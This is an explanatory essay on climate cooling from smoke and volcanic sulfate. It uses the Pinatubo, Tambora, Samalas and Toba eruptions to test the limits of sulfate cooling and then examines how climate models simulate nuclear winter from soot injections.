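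Smoke particles in the stratosphere speed up reactions that destroy ozone, the gas that shields life from ultraviolet light. Damany-Pearce and colleagues found lower ozone over the southern mid-latitudes after the Australian fires, and their simulations suggest that the smoke helped prolong the 2020 Antarctic ozone hole. *Smoke-charged vortex doubles hemispheric aerosol in the middle stratosphere* found that the smoke also increased ozone production higher up, enough to offset up to 70 percent of the loss below.

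Low smoke can darken a region far more than the thin layer in the stratosphere does. It sometimes cuts sunlight at the ground to 30 percent of its clear-sky value, according to Durand and colleagues. On August 29, 2023, Canadian smoke between 8 and 12 km over northern France had an optical depth of about 1, enough to block nearly two-thirds of direct sunlight. The darkness clears within days or weeks once the fires stop or the wind changes.

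Moderate smoke can help a forest for a few days, because scattered light reaches leaves that would otherwise be in shade. Photosynthesis in whole forests and fields generally peaks when 40 to 60 percent of the light is scattered. Thicker smoke blocks so much light that the loss outweighs this benefit, and when more than about 80 percent of the light is scattered, the vegetation and soil can release more carbon than they absorb.

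## What volcanic eruptions show

Large volcanic eruptions are the only events in recorded history that have put enough material into the stratosphere to measurably cool the whole planet, so they are the best available check on the later steps of the chain, in which particles in the stratosphere cool the ground. But the volcanic particles that cause this cooling are sulfate, which behaves differently from soot, especially in very large amounts.

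### From gas to droplets

Magma contains dissolved sulfur, which escapes as sulfur dioxide when the pressure drops during an eruption. If the gas reaches the stratosphere, it reacts with hydroxyl, a highly reactive fragment of the water molecule, and turns into sulfuric acid over several weeks. The acid condenses with water vapor into droplets, which grow as more acid condenses on them and as they merge.

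The droplets weigh more than the gas they came from, because every 64 grams of sulfur dioxide yield 98 grams of sulfuric acid and the droplets are typically about a quarter water. *Severe Global Cooling After Volcanic Super-Eruptions?* (McGraw, DallaSanta and colleagues, 2024) cites a measurement of 18.4 ± 4.5 Tg of sulfur dioxide for the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines. That would make about 38 Tg of droplets, close to the 35 Tg that Coupe and colleagues give. Some papers count only the sulfur atoms, which make up half the mass of sulfur dioxide, so papers can give 9, 18 or 35 Tg for the same eruption.

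A cloud from a tropical eruption circles the Earth within weeks but spreads toward the poles more slowly, because a barrier to mixing surrounds the tropical stratosphere. Niemeier and Timmreck (2015), in *What is the limit of climate engineering by stratospheric injection of SO2?*, simulated steady releases of sulfur and found that gas released outside this barrier moved toward the poles and left the stratosphere sooner. The height of the release mattered more than its position relative to the barrier. Sulfur released 5 km higher had about 50 percent more effect, mainly because the droplets had farther to fall. *Climate Engineering Responses to Climate Emergencies* (2009) gives the droplets' usual lifetime as one to two years.

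The volcanic explosivity index (VEI), which runs up to 8, ranks eruptions by the volume of material they throw out. Volume is a poor guide to cooling because most of the material is rock and ash that lands within days, and magmas differ greatly in how much sulfur they release. Mount St. Helens in 1980 and El Chichón in 1982 erupted roughly similar amounts of rock, but El Chichón released several times as much sulfur dioxide, and only El Chichón had a noticeable effect on climate. For Toba, an enormous eruption in Indonesia about 74,000 years ago, McGraw and colleagues cite sulfur dioxide estimates that differ by a factor of almost a hundred, from 70 to 6,600 Tg.

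Ice sheets hold a more direct record. Sulfate from an eruption falls with the snow, and a layer of the same age in both Greenland and Antarctica points to a cloud that covered much of the globe. Lin, Svensson and colleagues (2022), in *Magnitude, frequency and climate forcing of global volcanism*, found 85 such eruptions between 60,000 and 9,000 years ago. They used the sulfate to calculate each eruption's radiative forcing, the change it caused in the Earth's energy balance. The forcing from Tambora, which erupted in Indonesia in 1815, was about −6.5 watts per square meter.

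### Checking the prediction against Pinatubo

Pinatubo is the largest eruption whose cloud scientists have measured with modern instruments, so it is the clearest test of whether a known loss of sunlight produces the expected cooling.

The energy lost and the amount of water that has to cool are enough for a rough prediction. Sunlight at the surface fell by up to 4 watts per square meter. If that loss shrank with a residence time of 16 months, it added up to about 170 million joules per square meter. Cooling the top 100 m of the oceans, which cover 71 percent of the Earth, by 1 °C removes about 290 million joules for each square meter of the planet. If all the lost energy came from that layer, the surface should have cooled by at most about 0.6 °C. The real figure should be lower, because a cooler surface gives off less heat and the droplets trap some of the heat it gives off.

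McGraw and colleagues put the actual cooling at about 0.3 °C, and *Climate Engineering Responses to Climate Emergencies* puts it at 0.5 °C. In early 1992, before most of the cooling happened, James Hansen and his colleagues at NASA had forecast about half a degree. A later paper from Hansen's institute, *Climate simulations for 1880-2003 with GISS modelE*, reproduced strong cooling over the continents in the summer after the eruption. It also found that weather-station records after Krakatau in 1883 were consistent with its simulations. These later simulations are a weaker test than the forecast because the modelers already knew the observed temperatures.

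The oceans kept the cooling from Pinatubo's cloud small. According to *Climate Engineering Responses to Climate Emergencies*, the planet would eventually have cooled about six times as much, or roughly 3 °C, if the cloud had stayed up indefinitely.

Climate models agree less well with the evidence from older eruptions. *Top-of-atmosphere radiation over the last millennium reconstructed from proxies* (2025) used natural records of past temperature to average the response to pre-industrial tropical eruptions that injected at least 9 Tg of sulfur. The average cooling peaked at 0.17 °C, a third of what climate models simulated. Part of the gap probably arises because natural records tend to spread a sharp two-year dip over a longer period. The reconstruction also suggests that eruptions close together have a cumulative effect. After two eruptions in 1693 and 1695, the oceans lost heat for a decade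 and took 30 years to recover because five smaller eruptions interrupted the process.

### Tambora and the summer of 1816

Tambora released about 60 Tg of sulfur dioxide, more than three times as much as Pinatubo. The following year became known as the year without a summer. Cold and rain ruined crops in parts of Europe and North America, and hunger and riots followed. The University of Birmingham's 2022 news release *Risk of volcano catastrophe ‘a roll of the dice’, say experts* reports about 100,000 deaths near the volcano and an average global temperature drop of one degree.

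The three largest eruptions of the last thousand years by sulfur mass, in 1257, 1458 and 1815, probably cooled the globe by less than 1 °C on average. McGraw and Polvani (2025), in *Do Climate Models Support Claims of Volcanic Global Catastrophes?*, compared climate models with tree rings for these eruptions. In the tree rings, land north of the tropics generally cooled by no more than 1 °C in summer, and in some cases by only 0.5 °C. In most simulations, the rest of the world's land cooled about half as much. One reconstruction shows 1.7 °C of cooling for 1816, but 1 °C of that appears before Tambora erupted in 1815, probably because tree growth was still affected by an earlier eruption in 1809.

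McGraw and Polvani also dispute that distant eruptions caused several disasters historians have blamed on them, mostly by way of floods and droughts. Weather records show no abnormal monsoon in Bengal after Tambora erupted, although some writers trace the first cholera pandemic to a drought they say the eruption caused there. After the 1257 eruption of Samalas, also in Indonesia, 79 rain-sensitive tree-ring records, mainly from Europe and North America, show no unusual pattern. In simulations where the cooling matches that inferred from tree rings, rainfall stays within its normal range almost everywhere. The only change the models agree on is less rain in parts of equatorial Africa and South America.

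McGraw and Polvani's argument depends on trusting tree rings over climate models. Critics object that a tree that has almost stopped growing cannot record further cold. McGraw and Polvani answer that tree rings at least record something of the real climate, whereas the models' results differ widely. One model simulates more than 5 °C of cooling over northern land in the summer after the Samalas eruption, several times what the tree rings show. This is a good reason to doubt the most extreme claims about past eruptions, but a weaker reason to think that 1816 was harmless. Average cooling of half a degree across a hemisphere can include killing frosts in particular places, and even McGraw and Polvani accept that cooling within 1 °C might strain food supplies.

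During the Laki eruption in Iceland, a long fissure poured out lava and gas for eight months from June 1783, releasing an estimated 120 Tg of sulfur dioxide, about as much as Samalas. Much of it stayed in or near the troposphere, where rain and fog removed it, and researchers dispute how much it cooled the hemisphere. But the gas and fluorine poisoned pasture and livestock, and the resulting famine killed about a fifth of Iceland's people. Sulfur can therefore do great damage downwind without changing global temperature much.

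Greenland ice alone can also give a misleading picture of Laki-type eruptions. Lin and colleagues found that an Icelandic eruption about 55,400 years ago left almost 15 times as much sulfate in Greenland as Laki did, but hardly any in Antarctica. Its calculated forcing is the strongest on their list, but is probably too high because much of the sulfate may have reached Greenland through the lower atmosphere.

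### Why ever larger eruptions stop getting colder

Cooling does not increase in proportion to sulfur, because the droplets grow larger when there is more of it. An eruption with 2,000 Tg of sulfur dioxide would release more than a hundred times as much as Pinatubo did, but it could not cool the planet by the same factor.

McGraw and colleagues describe the growth with a power law. The droplets' effective radius peaked at about 0.55 micrometers after Pinatubo. For an eruption with a mass $M$ of sulfur dioxide,

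$r = 0.55\ \mu\text{m} \times \left(\dfrac{M}{18\ \text{Tg}}\right)^{k}$

If the extra sulfur forms only new droplets of the same size, $k$ is 0. If all of it condenses on the same number of droplets, each droplet's volume grows in proportion to the sulfur mass and its radius grows with the cube root of that mass, so $k$ is 1/3. The actual value is somewhere between 0 and 1/3. At 2,000 Tg, a $k$ of 1/5 gives a radius of 1.4 micrometers, 1/4 gives 1.8, and 1/3 gives 2.6.

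Larger sulfate droplets scatter less sunlight per gram, so they cool the ground less. The cloud's optical depth is proportional to its mass divided by the droplet radius. A gram of sulfate also warms the ground by absorbing heat given off by the Earth, and this warming is nearly the same for all droplet sizes because the heat has much longer wavelengths than sunlight. The warming cancels the cooling at a radius of about 2 micrometers, and clouds of larger droplets warm the ground. Larger droplets also fall out faster, which shortens their effect.

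McGraw and colleagues simulated 28 combinations of sulfur mass and droplet size. With 2,000 Tg of sulfur dioxide, a common assumption for Toba, the peak response ranged from about 11 °C of cooling to about 2 °C of warming, depending only on droplet size. Earlier studies of similar eruptions had found cooling ranging from 2 to 4 °C to more than 8 °C. For the same 2,000 Tg, the peak droplet size in those studies' simulations ranged from 0.75 to 1.87 micrometers. When McGraw and colleagues looked up the cooling in their own runs for the earlier studies' masses and droplet sizes, they closely reproduced the earlier results. They could not do so with the masses alone, so differences in droplet size explain most of the earlier disagreement about super-eruptions.

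Nobody has measured the droplets after an eruption larger than Pinatubo, so the group estimated their size from Samalas. A simulated Samalas, with 120 Tg of sulfur dioxide, matches the roughly 1 °C of summer cooling in northern tree rings if the droplets are 0.86 to 1.22 micrometers. If droplet size follows a curve from Pinatubo through the middle of that range and on to larger eruptions, cooling peaks at less than 1 °C, at about 200 Tg, and weakens with more sulfur. Allowing for uncertainty, the group considers global cooling above 1.5 °C unlikely at any mass, and above 5 °C highly unlikely.

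The 1.5 °C limit is plausible but far from settled. The middle of the droplet-size range for Samalas, 1.04 micrometers, implies a $k$ of almost exactly 1/3, the theoretical maximum. The group's detailed model of droplet growth gave 1/4, and at that value cooling levels off near 300 Tg instead of reversing. If tree rings understate the cooling after Samalas, the droplets were smaller than estimated and the limit is higher. The simulations also ignored the faster fall of large droplets, and no detailed droplet model has yet produced the 2-micrometer droplets that warming requires. But the idea that cooling has some limit has broader support. *Radiative forcing by super-volcano eruptions* (2024) simulated eruptions up to the largest known and found that both the peak energy imbalance and the peak cooling level off.

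The table's optical depths for Tambora, Samalas and Toba are rough estimates. Pinatubo's 35 Tg of droplets would have an optical depth of 0.18 if spread evenly, and the estimates are scaled up from that value using $k = 1/4$.

| Eruption | Sulfur dioxide (Tg) | Optical depth | Cooling | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pinatubo, 1991 | 18 | 0.18 | 0.3–0.5 °C, global | mostly near the volcano |
| Tambora, 1815 | 60 | 0.4 | about 0.5–1 °C, northern summers on land | about 100,000 local deaths, hunger in Europe |
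| Laki, 1783 | about 120, over eight months | not comparable | disputed | famine in Iceland |
| Samalas, 1257 | 120 | 0.7 | about 1 °C, northern summers on land | disputed |
| Toba, about 74,000 years ago | 70–6,600 | 6, for 2,000 Tg | unknown, and possibly a slight warming | no firm evidence of worldwide harm |

### Sulfur released without a pause

Geoengineering researchers, who study deliberately releasing sulfur to offset global warming, have found the same limit. Niemeier and Timmreck simulated continuous releases over the Equator. Increasing the release from 10 to 100 Tg of sulfur a year made the forcing only about four times as strong, taking it from −2 to −8.5 watts per square meter. Doubling the release to 200 Tg would strengthen the forcing by just 40 percent, according to a curve they fitted to their results.

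Their figures also show that larger droplets limited the optical depth almost entirely by scattering less light for their mass, since they fell out only slightly faster. Ten times the release kept almost ten times as much sulfur aloft, 62 Tg instead of 6.4, but raised the optical depth only from 0.18 to 0.79. In one respect, a steady release makes the problem worse than a single eruption would, because new small droplets keep colliding with large old ones and merging into them.

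In their model, it took 45 Tg of sulfur a year, roughly six Pinatubo eruptions annually, to offset the extra greenhouse warming of about 5.5 watts per square meter expected between 2020 and 2100 under a high-emission scenario. Kleinschmitt, Boucher and Platt (2018), in *Sensitivity of the radiative forcing by stratospheric sulfur geoengineering*, used another model and found that continuous release at the Equator could not produce a forcing stronger than −2 watts per square meter. In both models, each added ton of sulfur has less effect than the last, but their estimates of the limit differ by more than a factor of four. No experiment or eruption has come close to testing either estimate.

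### Did Toba nearly end humanity?

In 1998 the anthropologist Stanley Ambrose proposed that a volcanic winter after Toba caused a bottleneck, a sharp fall in the human population. Others linked the eruption to a shift in the glacial climate. Both ideas require cooling many times stronger than Pinatubo's.

The evidence that McGraw and colleagues review gives little support to either. Excavations in northern India and South Africa show that people lived at the same sites before and after Toba's ash fell. Sediments in Lake Malawi, in East Africa, show little change in the lake's life, whereas researchers estimate that a local cooling of 4 °C would have wiped out some of its species. Ice cores record a cold period of about a thousand years close to the time of the eruption, but Toba is unlikely to have caused it, because the eruption's effects end within a few decades in simulations.

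McGraw and colleagues compared these records with three simulations of the Toba eruption, which all used 2,000 Tg of sulfur dioxide but differed in droplet size. Only the simulation with the smallest droplets, 1.4 micrometers, cooled Lake Malawi by more than 4 °C. The other two, one with moderate cooling and one with moderate warming, are compatible with the site records.

People may also have survived at a few sites because those places escaped the worst effects, as a 2021 study by Black and colleagues suggested. In the newer simulations, the climate in northern India and at Lake Malawi mostly changed as much as the global average or more, which counts against that explanation. But the two models disagree about regional patterns, and neither predicts them reliably. Many people could also have died at sites that appear continuously settled, since people can return within a generation and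 leave no visible gap. The records make a near-extinction unlikely, but they don't establish how much Toba cooled the world.

### How often large eruptions happen

Lin and colleagues counted 69 eruptions with a stronger forcing than Tambora's in the parts of the glacial period and early Holocene (the present warm period) that their ice cores cover. Those parts total about 43,000 years, so such eruptions happened once every 625 years on average. Twenty-five of them were stronger than any eruption of the last 2,500 years, so recorded history does not include the strongest eruptions.

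This rate appears to be the basis for a widely quoted warning of a one-in-six chance of a magnitude 7 eruption in the next hundred years. The figure is in the University of Birmingham release on *Huge volcanic eruptions* (Cassidy and Mani, 2022), a Nature commentary that called for much more preparation. At one eruption every 625 years, the chance in a century is 15 percent, close to one in six. But magnitude measures the amount of material erupted, while the ice cores record sulfur. Counts based on volcanic deposits give only 0.3 eruptions of VEI 7 per thousand years, or about a 3 percent chance per century. That count is surely too low because old deposits erode or lie buried, while some of the eruptions recorded in the ice may have been smaller than Tambora but rich in sulfur. The ice-core rate is more relevant to cooling.

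Estimates of how often super-eruptions (VEI 8) occur differ even more. Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) estimate one about every 15,000 years in *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, a RAND study for the US government, and know of no credible way to prevent one. The ice cores contain three eruptions with forcing at least as strong as that of the last known super-eruption, at Taupo in New Zealand about 25,000 years ago, or one every 14,000 years. Deposits suggest one every 100,000 years. Three events in the ice are so few that, through chance alone, the true average interval could be anywhere from about 5,000 to 70,000 years.

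If cooling from sulfur does level off, an eruption like Samalas might cool the planet almost as much as one like Toba. Eruptions like Samalas are also far more likely in any given century.

### From sulfate to soot

Soot cools the climate far more per ton than volcanic droplets do. Pinatubo's 35 Tg of droplets lowered the global temperature by 0.3 to 0.5 °C, or about 0.01 °C per Tg. Robock and colleagues simulated a cooling of about 1.25 °C from 5 Tg of soot, or 0.25 °C per Tg. By these figures, soot is 17 to 29 times as effective, which is in line with its effect on sunlight at the surface. Soot should also last longer. Pinatubo's droplets had mostly gone within three years, whereas simulated soot from a war between India and Pakistan has a residence time of four to nearly nine years, long enough for the oceans to cool much further.

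The limit on volcanic cooling does not apply to soot. Sulfate cooling is limited because large droplets scatter less sunlight per gram and trap heat. Soot absorbs sunlight, and clumping hardly changes how much it absorbs per gram. Mild cooling after the Toba eruption would therefore not be evidence that a nuclear winter would also be mild.

Past eruptions show that a layer of particles in the stratosphere can spread worldwide, that land cools within months of losing sunlight, and that the oceans delay both the cooling and the recovery. They do not show how much soot a city fire makes or how much of it rises above the rain. They also do not show how long black smoke stays aloft, because volcanic sulfate, unlike black smoke, does not absorb enough sunlight to heat the air around it and rise higher.

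Models tend to simulate more cooling than tree rings record, which could matter for soot too, depending on the cause. If the simulated sulfate droplets are too small, the error affects only sulfate. If the simulated climate reacts too strongly to any loss of sunlight, forecasts of nuclear winter are also too cold. The work on Samalas suggests that droplet size is the cause, because changing only that brought the same model into line with the tree rings. However, nobody has measured the size of those droplets, so it is easy to adjust. Pinatubo provides better evidence because satellites measured its cloud. Models that start from those measurements simulate about the right amount of cooling, which would be unlikely if they severely overestimated the climate's response to lost sunlight.

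## How climate models turn soot into cooling

Climate modelers can check their results against the 1991 eruption of Pinatubo, because scientists measured both the cloud and the cooling that followed. No comparable measurements exist for soot from burning cities, so every estimate of how much a nuclear war would cool the planet comes from a simulation. Most of these simulations leave out the fires. The modeler puts a chosen mass of soot into the upper air, and the model calculates what happens next.

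### What the modeler chooses

An Earth system model divides the atmosphere and ocean into boxes and calculates, in short time steps, how air, water, heat and radiation move between them. In a Canadian model that researchers first applied to nuclear war in 2025, the boxes are about 300 km across and stacked in 49 layers from the ground to the upper stratosphere.

The modeler chooses how much soot to add, over which countries, at what height, in which season and over how many days, as well as the size and composition of the particles. A common setup adds pure black carbon over one week, spread evenly between about 9 and 13.5 km above the warring countries. The total mass matters most, but the other choices also affect the result. For example, soot released in the tropics gets strong sunlight all year, which helps it rise. Zhuo, Pausata and colleagues (2026), in *Tropical Small-Scale Nuclear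 War Fire Emissions Cause Greater Ozone Depletion*, found that a small war in the tropics destroyed more ozone than a large one farther from the Equator.

Modelers also need a comparison run without soot. Because weather varies on its own, they usually simulate the war several times from different starting conditions, average the results, and subtract the run without soot.

### What the model calculates

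The model follows the soot as it rises, spreads and falls out. At every step it works out how much sunlight still reaches each patch of ground, and from that how fast the surface cools:

$\dfrac{\Delta T}{\Delta t} = \dfrac{F}{C}$

Here $F$ is the energy that each square meter of surface loses per second, and $C$ is the heat needed to warm that square meter and the material below that quickly exchanges heat with it by 1 °C. According to the National Academies, the soil involved in this exchange stores roughly as much heat as 1 m of seawater, whereas the well-mixed top layer of the ocean is nearly 70 m deep. If both lose 100 watts per square meter, the land at first cools by about 1.6 °C a day and the ocean by 0.03 °C. The cooling then slows because a colder surface gives off less heat and winds carry warmth from the sea over the land. Land reaches a new balance within about a month, while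 the upper ocean takes roughly a decade.

Two feedbacks strengthen the cooling. Snow and sea ice spread and reflect more sunlight, and colder air holds less water vapor, so it sends less heat back to the ground. Models simulate both feedbacks fairly well, but they simulate clouds less well. If the soot stays in the stratosphere, clouds probably add to the cooling, but if much of it stays lower and mixes with clouds, the net effect is highly uncertain.

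Rainfall declines because a colder surface evaporates less water. Research on global warming suggests that rainfall changes by 3 to 7 percent per degree. Soot also reduces rainfall by warming the air high up while the ground cools, because warm air above cold air suppresses the rising currents that make rain.

The ocean and sea ice respond last. When Mills and colleagues simulated 5 Tg of soot, the top 100 m of the ocean cooled by up to 0.6 °C and stayed cold for at least a decade, and the deep ocean was still cooling after 25 years. Arctic sea ice grew by 10 to 25 percent, peaking in years four to seven, and Antarctic sea ice grew by 20 to 75 percent, peaking later.

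### A 150 Tg war over ten years

The 2019 simulation by Coupe and colleagues is the most detailed account of a large war between the United States and Russia. It begins in May, and 150 Tg of soot enters the air over both countries within a week.

Sunlight starts lifting the soot at once, and within weeks the smoke covers much of the Northern Hemisphere. It blocks 60 to 70 percent of the sunlight, so temperatures over much of the northern continents drop below freezing in summer. In the first winter, however, parts of the Arctic and northern Eurasia are warmer than normal, though still below freezing, because the heated stratosphere strengthens the westerly winds around the North Pole, and these winds carry sea air inland.

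With a residence time of 3.5 years, about 98 Tg of soot would remain aloft in the middle of the second year. For that amount, the National Academies' fitted curves give a loss of about 115 of the 184 watts per square meter of sunlight that normally reach the ground. The corresponding cooling is 8 to 9.5 °C, depending on which of two fits is used. Rainfall drops by about 1.6 mm a day, nearly 60 percent of the global average.

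Cooling and drying are worst between the second and fifth years. Another study with the same climate model found that all but its smallest soot injection caused a several-year El Niño, a warming of the eastern tropical Pacific relative to its surroundings. The study calls this a "Nuclear Niño."

By the tenth year, the soot still aloft blocks only about 5 watts of sunlight per square meter. The land can recover quickly once the light returns, but in simulations that Harrison and colleagues published in 2022, the sea surface took decades to recover from 150 Tg of soot and the deep water took hundreds of years.

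The National Academies are inconsistent on whether the cooling would amount to a new ice age. Their summary mentions "potentially triggering long-lasting ice age conditions," but the chapter on climate finds no evidence that up to 150 Tg of soot would cause a runaway growth of ice that kept the Earth cold for decades or centuries. The chapter is the better guide because it is based on the simulation results. The deep ocean can stay altered for centuries without ice sheets advancing over the continents.

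News reports have also been imprecise about the timing and size of the cooling. Chris Barncard, writing for the University of Wisconsin–Madison about Harrison's study, said global temperatures would drop by 13 °F (about 7 °C) within a month of a war between the United States and Russia or between India and Pakistan. That can't be right for the usual India–Pakistan scenario, in which 5 Tg of soot causes cooling that peaks at about 1.4 °C after two years or more. Even for 150 Tg it looks too fast, because the upper ocean could cool by only about 1 °C in a month, and land would have to cool by an average of about 22 °C to bring the global average down by 7 °C.

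### From one column of air to a whole planet

In 1983 Turco, Toon, Ackerman, Pollack and Sagan published the first nuclear winter calculation, which represented the atmosphere as a single layered column of air with no winds and no neighboring ocean. For wars of several thousand megatons, they calculated that average light levels could drop to a few percent of normal and that land temperatures could fall to −15 to −25 °C.

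A single-column model is good at calculating how smoke intercepts light, but it exaggerates the cooling of land because it leaves out the sea air that would warm it. The 1983 team knew this and warned that real cooling would be smaller, especially near coasts. The model also cannot calculate how smoke spreads, so the team had to assume that the smoke formed an even layer.

In the following years, three-dimensional models added winds and ocean heat. In 1986, climate scientists Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider argued that the cooling would be considerably milder and shorter than the 1983 paper had suggested, and their version became popularly known as "nuclear autumn". But the computers of the time could simulate the smoke for only weeks or months, and most models included too little of the stratosphere for the smoke to rise into. Some later models showed strong heating at high altitudes.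 In a 1990 study that the National Academies cite, Kao and colleagues found that smoke warmed large parts of the stratosphere by more than 50 °C.

In 2007, Alan Robock and his colleagues simulated ten years of soot's effects on climate with a model that included a full ocean and reached up to 80 km. With 150 Tg of soot, the globe cooled by 7 to 8 °C and was still 4 °C colder than normal after a decade, because the soot had risen so high that little of it came down. Coupe and colleagues repeated the case in 2019 with a finer grid and particles that could clump. In their simulation, the soot cleared faster, but the first few years were slightly colder.

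If 70 percent of 50 Tg of soot, close to the 1983 paper's total, were still aloft in the second year, the fitted curves would give roughly 5 °C of global cooling, or something like 8 to 11 °C over land. This is far less than the 1983 model calculated for land, so the critics of the 1980s were right about how deep the cold would be. But the cooling would last for years, which nobody in the 1980s could simulate, and the original team was therefore closer to right about its importance.

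The table compares the main results. It uses the National Academies' averages and fitted curves for the results from several models run with 5 Tg of soot, and for the cooling and rain loss in the 2019 run with 150 Tg.

| Simulation | Soot added (Tg) | Sunlight lost at the ground | Global cooling | Rain lost | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several models, regional war | 5 | about 6% in the second year | 1.4 °C at peak | 5–7% | 7–10 years for sunlight |
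| Exeter, 2026 | 5 | a sharp drop | about 1 °C in the first year, Northern Hemisphere only | substantial in mid-latitude farming regions | about 6 years |
| Canadian model, 2025 | 12 | 8% in the first two months | 0.4 °C at first, 0.2 °C in years 6–15 | a lasting decrease | close to 20 years |
| Canadian model, 2025 | 24 | 15% in the first two months | 0.6 °C at first, 0.6 °C in years 6–15 | a lasting decrease | close to 20 years |
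| Toon and colleagues, 2019 | 16–36 | 20–35% | 2–5 °C | 15–30% | more than 10 years |
| Robock and colleagues, 2007 | 150 | 60–70% | 7–8 °C | 45% | still 4 °C colder after 10 years |
| Coupe and colleagues, 2019 | 150 | 60–70% | 8–9.5 °C | nearly 60% | soot mostly gone after 10 years |

### The Canadian model and its warm summer

The two Canadian rows don't fit the pattern because they show much less cooling than one would expect from so much soot.

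In a December 2025 preprint, *Unexpected land-surface warming following a low-to-moderate forcing hypothetical nuclear war*, Cheung, Kushner and colleagues simulated a war between the United States and Russia that puts 12, 16, 20 or 24 Tg of soot into the upper air. They chose these amounts because most studies of such a war had simulated 150 Tg without trying smaller amounts. They also wanted to use a model developed independently of those already in use. The model they used became unstable above about 40 Tg. They ran the 20 Tg case 15 times and the others three times each. Every run started on January 1 and covered 20 years.

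In the first two months the globe cooled as expected, by 0.4 °C with 12 Tg and 0.6 °C with 24 Tg. In the 20 Tg runs, some continental interiors cooled by about 8 °C. From June to August, however, the globe was 0.36 °C warmer than normal with 12 Tg and only 0.1 °C colder with 24 Tg. With 20 Tg, it was 3 to 5 °C warmer around Tibet, 2 to 3 °C warmer in western North America and southern Greenland, and 1 to 2 °C warmer in northern Africa. The cold had returned by the end of the year. Rainfall stayed below normal throughout.

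Cheung and colleagues attribute the warming to the soot's low altitude. More than two-thirds of it stayed below about 15 km and was gone within a year. While it remained, it heated the air, which sent more heat down to the ground. This added about 6 watts per square meter in the first summer, nearly the same for 12 Tg of soot as for 24. The loss of sunlight was twice as large with 24 Tg, so there was net warming only with 12 Tg. The warmed air aloft also reduced the heat the ground lost through rising air and evaporation.

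Two referees asked for more evidence. One of them, Robock, objected in a public review of the preprint that the study didn't explain its result. He asked for maps of soot and clouds over the regions that warmed. Soot might have evaporated the clouds there, or a weaker monsoon might have brought fewer clouds, as he and colleagues had found in simulations of a volcanic eruption. He also asked why the soot disappeared so quickly, and why the team hadn't used the same soot amounts as Toon and colleagues in 2019, which would have allowed a direct comparison.

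The anonymous second referee doubted that three runs were enough to show a difference between 12 and 24 Tg. The referee also pointed out that the ground lost about twice as much sunlight as it gained in downward heat, so the added heat could not explain the warming by itself. A shift in the winds seemed a likelier cause.

The team replied to Robock in April 2026 with new maps. The regions that warmed normally have few clouds, and cloud cover increased over northern Africa, which rules out cloud loss as the cause of warming there. The air above the warmed regions held more water vapor, and calculations for a cloudless sky also showed the extra downward heat, so the team proposed that water vapor had amplified the heating. They said soot lasted three to four years in their model's stratosphere, within the range of two to eight years in earlier work, but conceded that the model's low ceiling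 might limit how high soot can rise. They had chosen about 20 Tg of soot because a 1990 estimate by Turco and colleagues gave that as the minimum a full-scale war would emit.

The reply is stronger on clouds over Africa than on the two larger problems. Cloud cover decreased in parts of Tibet and western North America, so clouds may still have contributed to the warming there. A lifetime of three to four years applies only to soot that reaches the stratosphere above 15 km, and most of this soot never did. The objection about three runs is fair for the comparison between 12 and 24 Tg, but it has little bearing on the regional warming in the 20 Tg case, which is based on 15 runs.

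Some of the soot's quick loss may be realistic. Spread over the whole of the United States and Russia, 12 Tg is about 0.4 grams per square meter, a third as much per square meter as 5 Tg over India and Pakistan. Thinner smoke heats the air less and so rises less, and there is little sunlight in a northern January to lift it, whereas earlier runs with 150 Tg started in May. But the model also has a coarse stratosphere, treats all soot as ready to take up water from the start, and doesn't let particles clump. The warm summer remains a single model's result until another model reproduces it, and no final version of the paper had appeared by October 2026.

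### A war at the Ukraine–Russia border

In *Nuclear Conflict in Eastern Europe*, Ranjithkumar, Mayne and colleagues (2026) at the University of Exeter used another model, the UK Earth System Model, to simulate a smaller war at the Ukraine–Russia border, farther north than the usual India–Pakistan case. The simulated war releases 5 Tg of black carbon into the stratosphere.

The Northern Hemisphere cooled by about 1 °C on average in the first year. The University of Exeter news release *Nuclear War at Ukraine-Russia border could trigger years of global climate disruption* gives regional drops of around 5 °C in Russia and 4 °C in the United States, and a duration of about six years. Ranjithkumar and colleagues report that the tropical rain belt moved 2 to 6 degrees south. Such a shift is expected when the north cools more than the south, since the belt tends to move toward the warmer hemisphere.

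The simulation also tracked long-lived radioactive material attached to the soot, and about 40 percent of that material fell in the Southern Hemisphere. Soot from a war at about 50 degrees north therefore spread over most of the planet.

These results agree fairly well with earlier simulations of 5 Tg of soot, which is useful because the study used a different model. The amount of soot is harder to accept, because producing 5 Tg at 20 grams of soot per kilogram of fuel would require burning 250 Tg. The study's supplement estimates that the whole border region, 600,000 km² with about 30 million people, contains 210 to 450 Tg of burnable material, so more than half would have to burn even at the higher estimate. A hundred Hiroshima-sized fires would cover about 0.2 percent of the region. The study is therefore a poor forecast of how much soot such a war would produce, though it is a good test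 of what 5 Tg from that latitude would do.

### Where the disagreements come from

For small injections, a product of four factors roughly reproduces the peak cooling in the models:

$\Delta T = M \times f \times s \times c$

The averages that the National Academies compiled for the standard regional war are 5 teragrams of soot added to the upper air ($M$), 70 percent of it still aloft in the second year ($f$), 2.9 watts per square meter of sunlight lost per teragram ($s$), and 0.14 °C of cooling per watt per square meter of lost sunlight ($c$). Multiplying these values gives 1.4 °C of cooling.

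The most famous disagreement is over $M$, the amount of soot assumed. In the Los Alamos simulation by Reisner and colleagues, only about 0.8 Tg of soot initially entered the stratosphere. At the usual rate of about 0.27 °C per teragram, that would cool the globe by 0.2 °C, which is hard to distinguish from ordinary variation. Reisner's group and Mills and colleagues disagree about fires and smoke but hardly at all about climate. Their simulations gave the soot similar lifetimes, about eight years in the Los Alamos case.

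The share of soot kept aloft, $f$, varies more than the averages suggest. Published lifetimes for 5 Tg of soot range from two or three years in the Livermore model to about eight, but this makes only a modest difference in the second year. The Canadian model differs more. Judging by its peak amounts and lifetimes above 15 km, only about 1.5 of its 12 Tg, or 3.9 of its 24 Tg, would remain above that height in the middle of the second year. By then, its largest war scenario leaves about as much soot aloft as other models retain from 5 Tg, which largely explains why its cooling is mild.

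Models differ less in the climate's response, $s$ and $c$. For small injections, the sunlight lost per teragram aloft is nearly the same in all of them, and the Canadian figures are mostly close to the rest. The cooling per watt varies by about a fifth among the models with a full ocean. It seems to be lower for large wars, at 0.083 °C, but that figure comes mainly from one set of simulations.

Some of this agreement is weaker than it looks, because Mills, Reisner, Toon, Coupe and their colleagues all used versions of the same American model. An error in that model would appear in all of their results. Every published study of how nuclear war would alter ocean circulation also depends on it. The 2007 model, the Exeter model and the Canadian model are valuable mainly because they were developed elsewhere.

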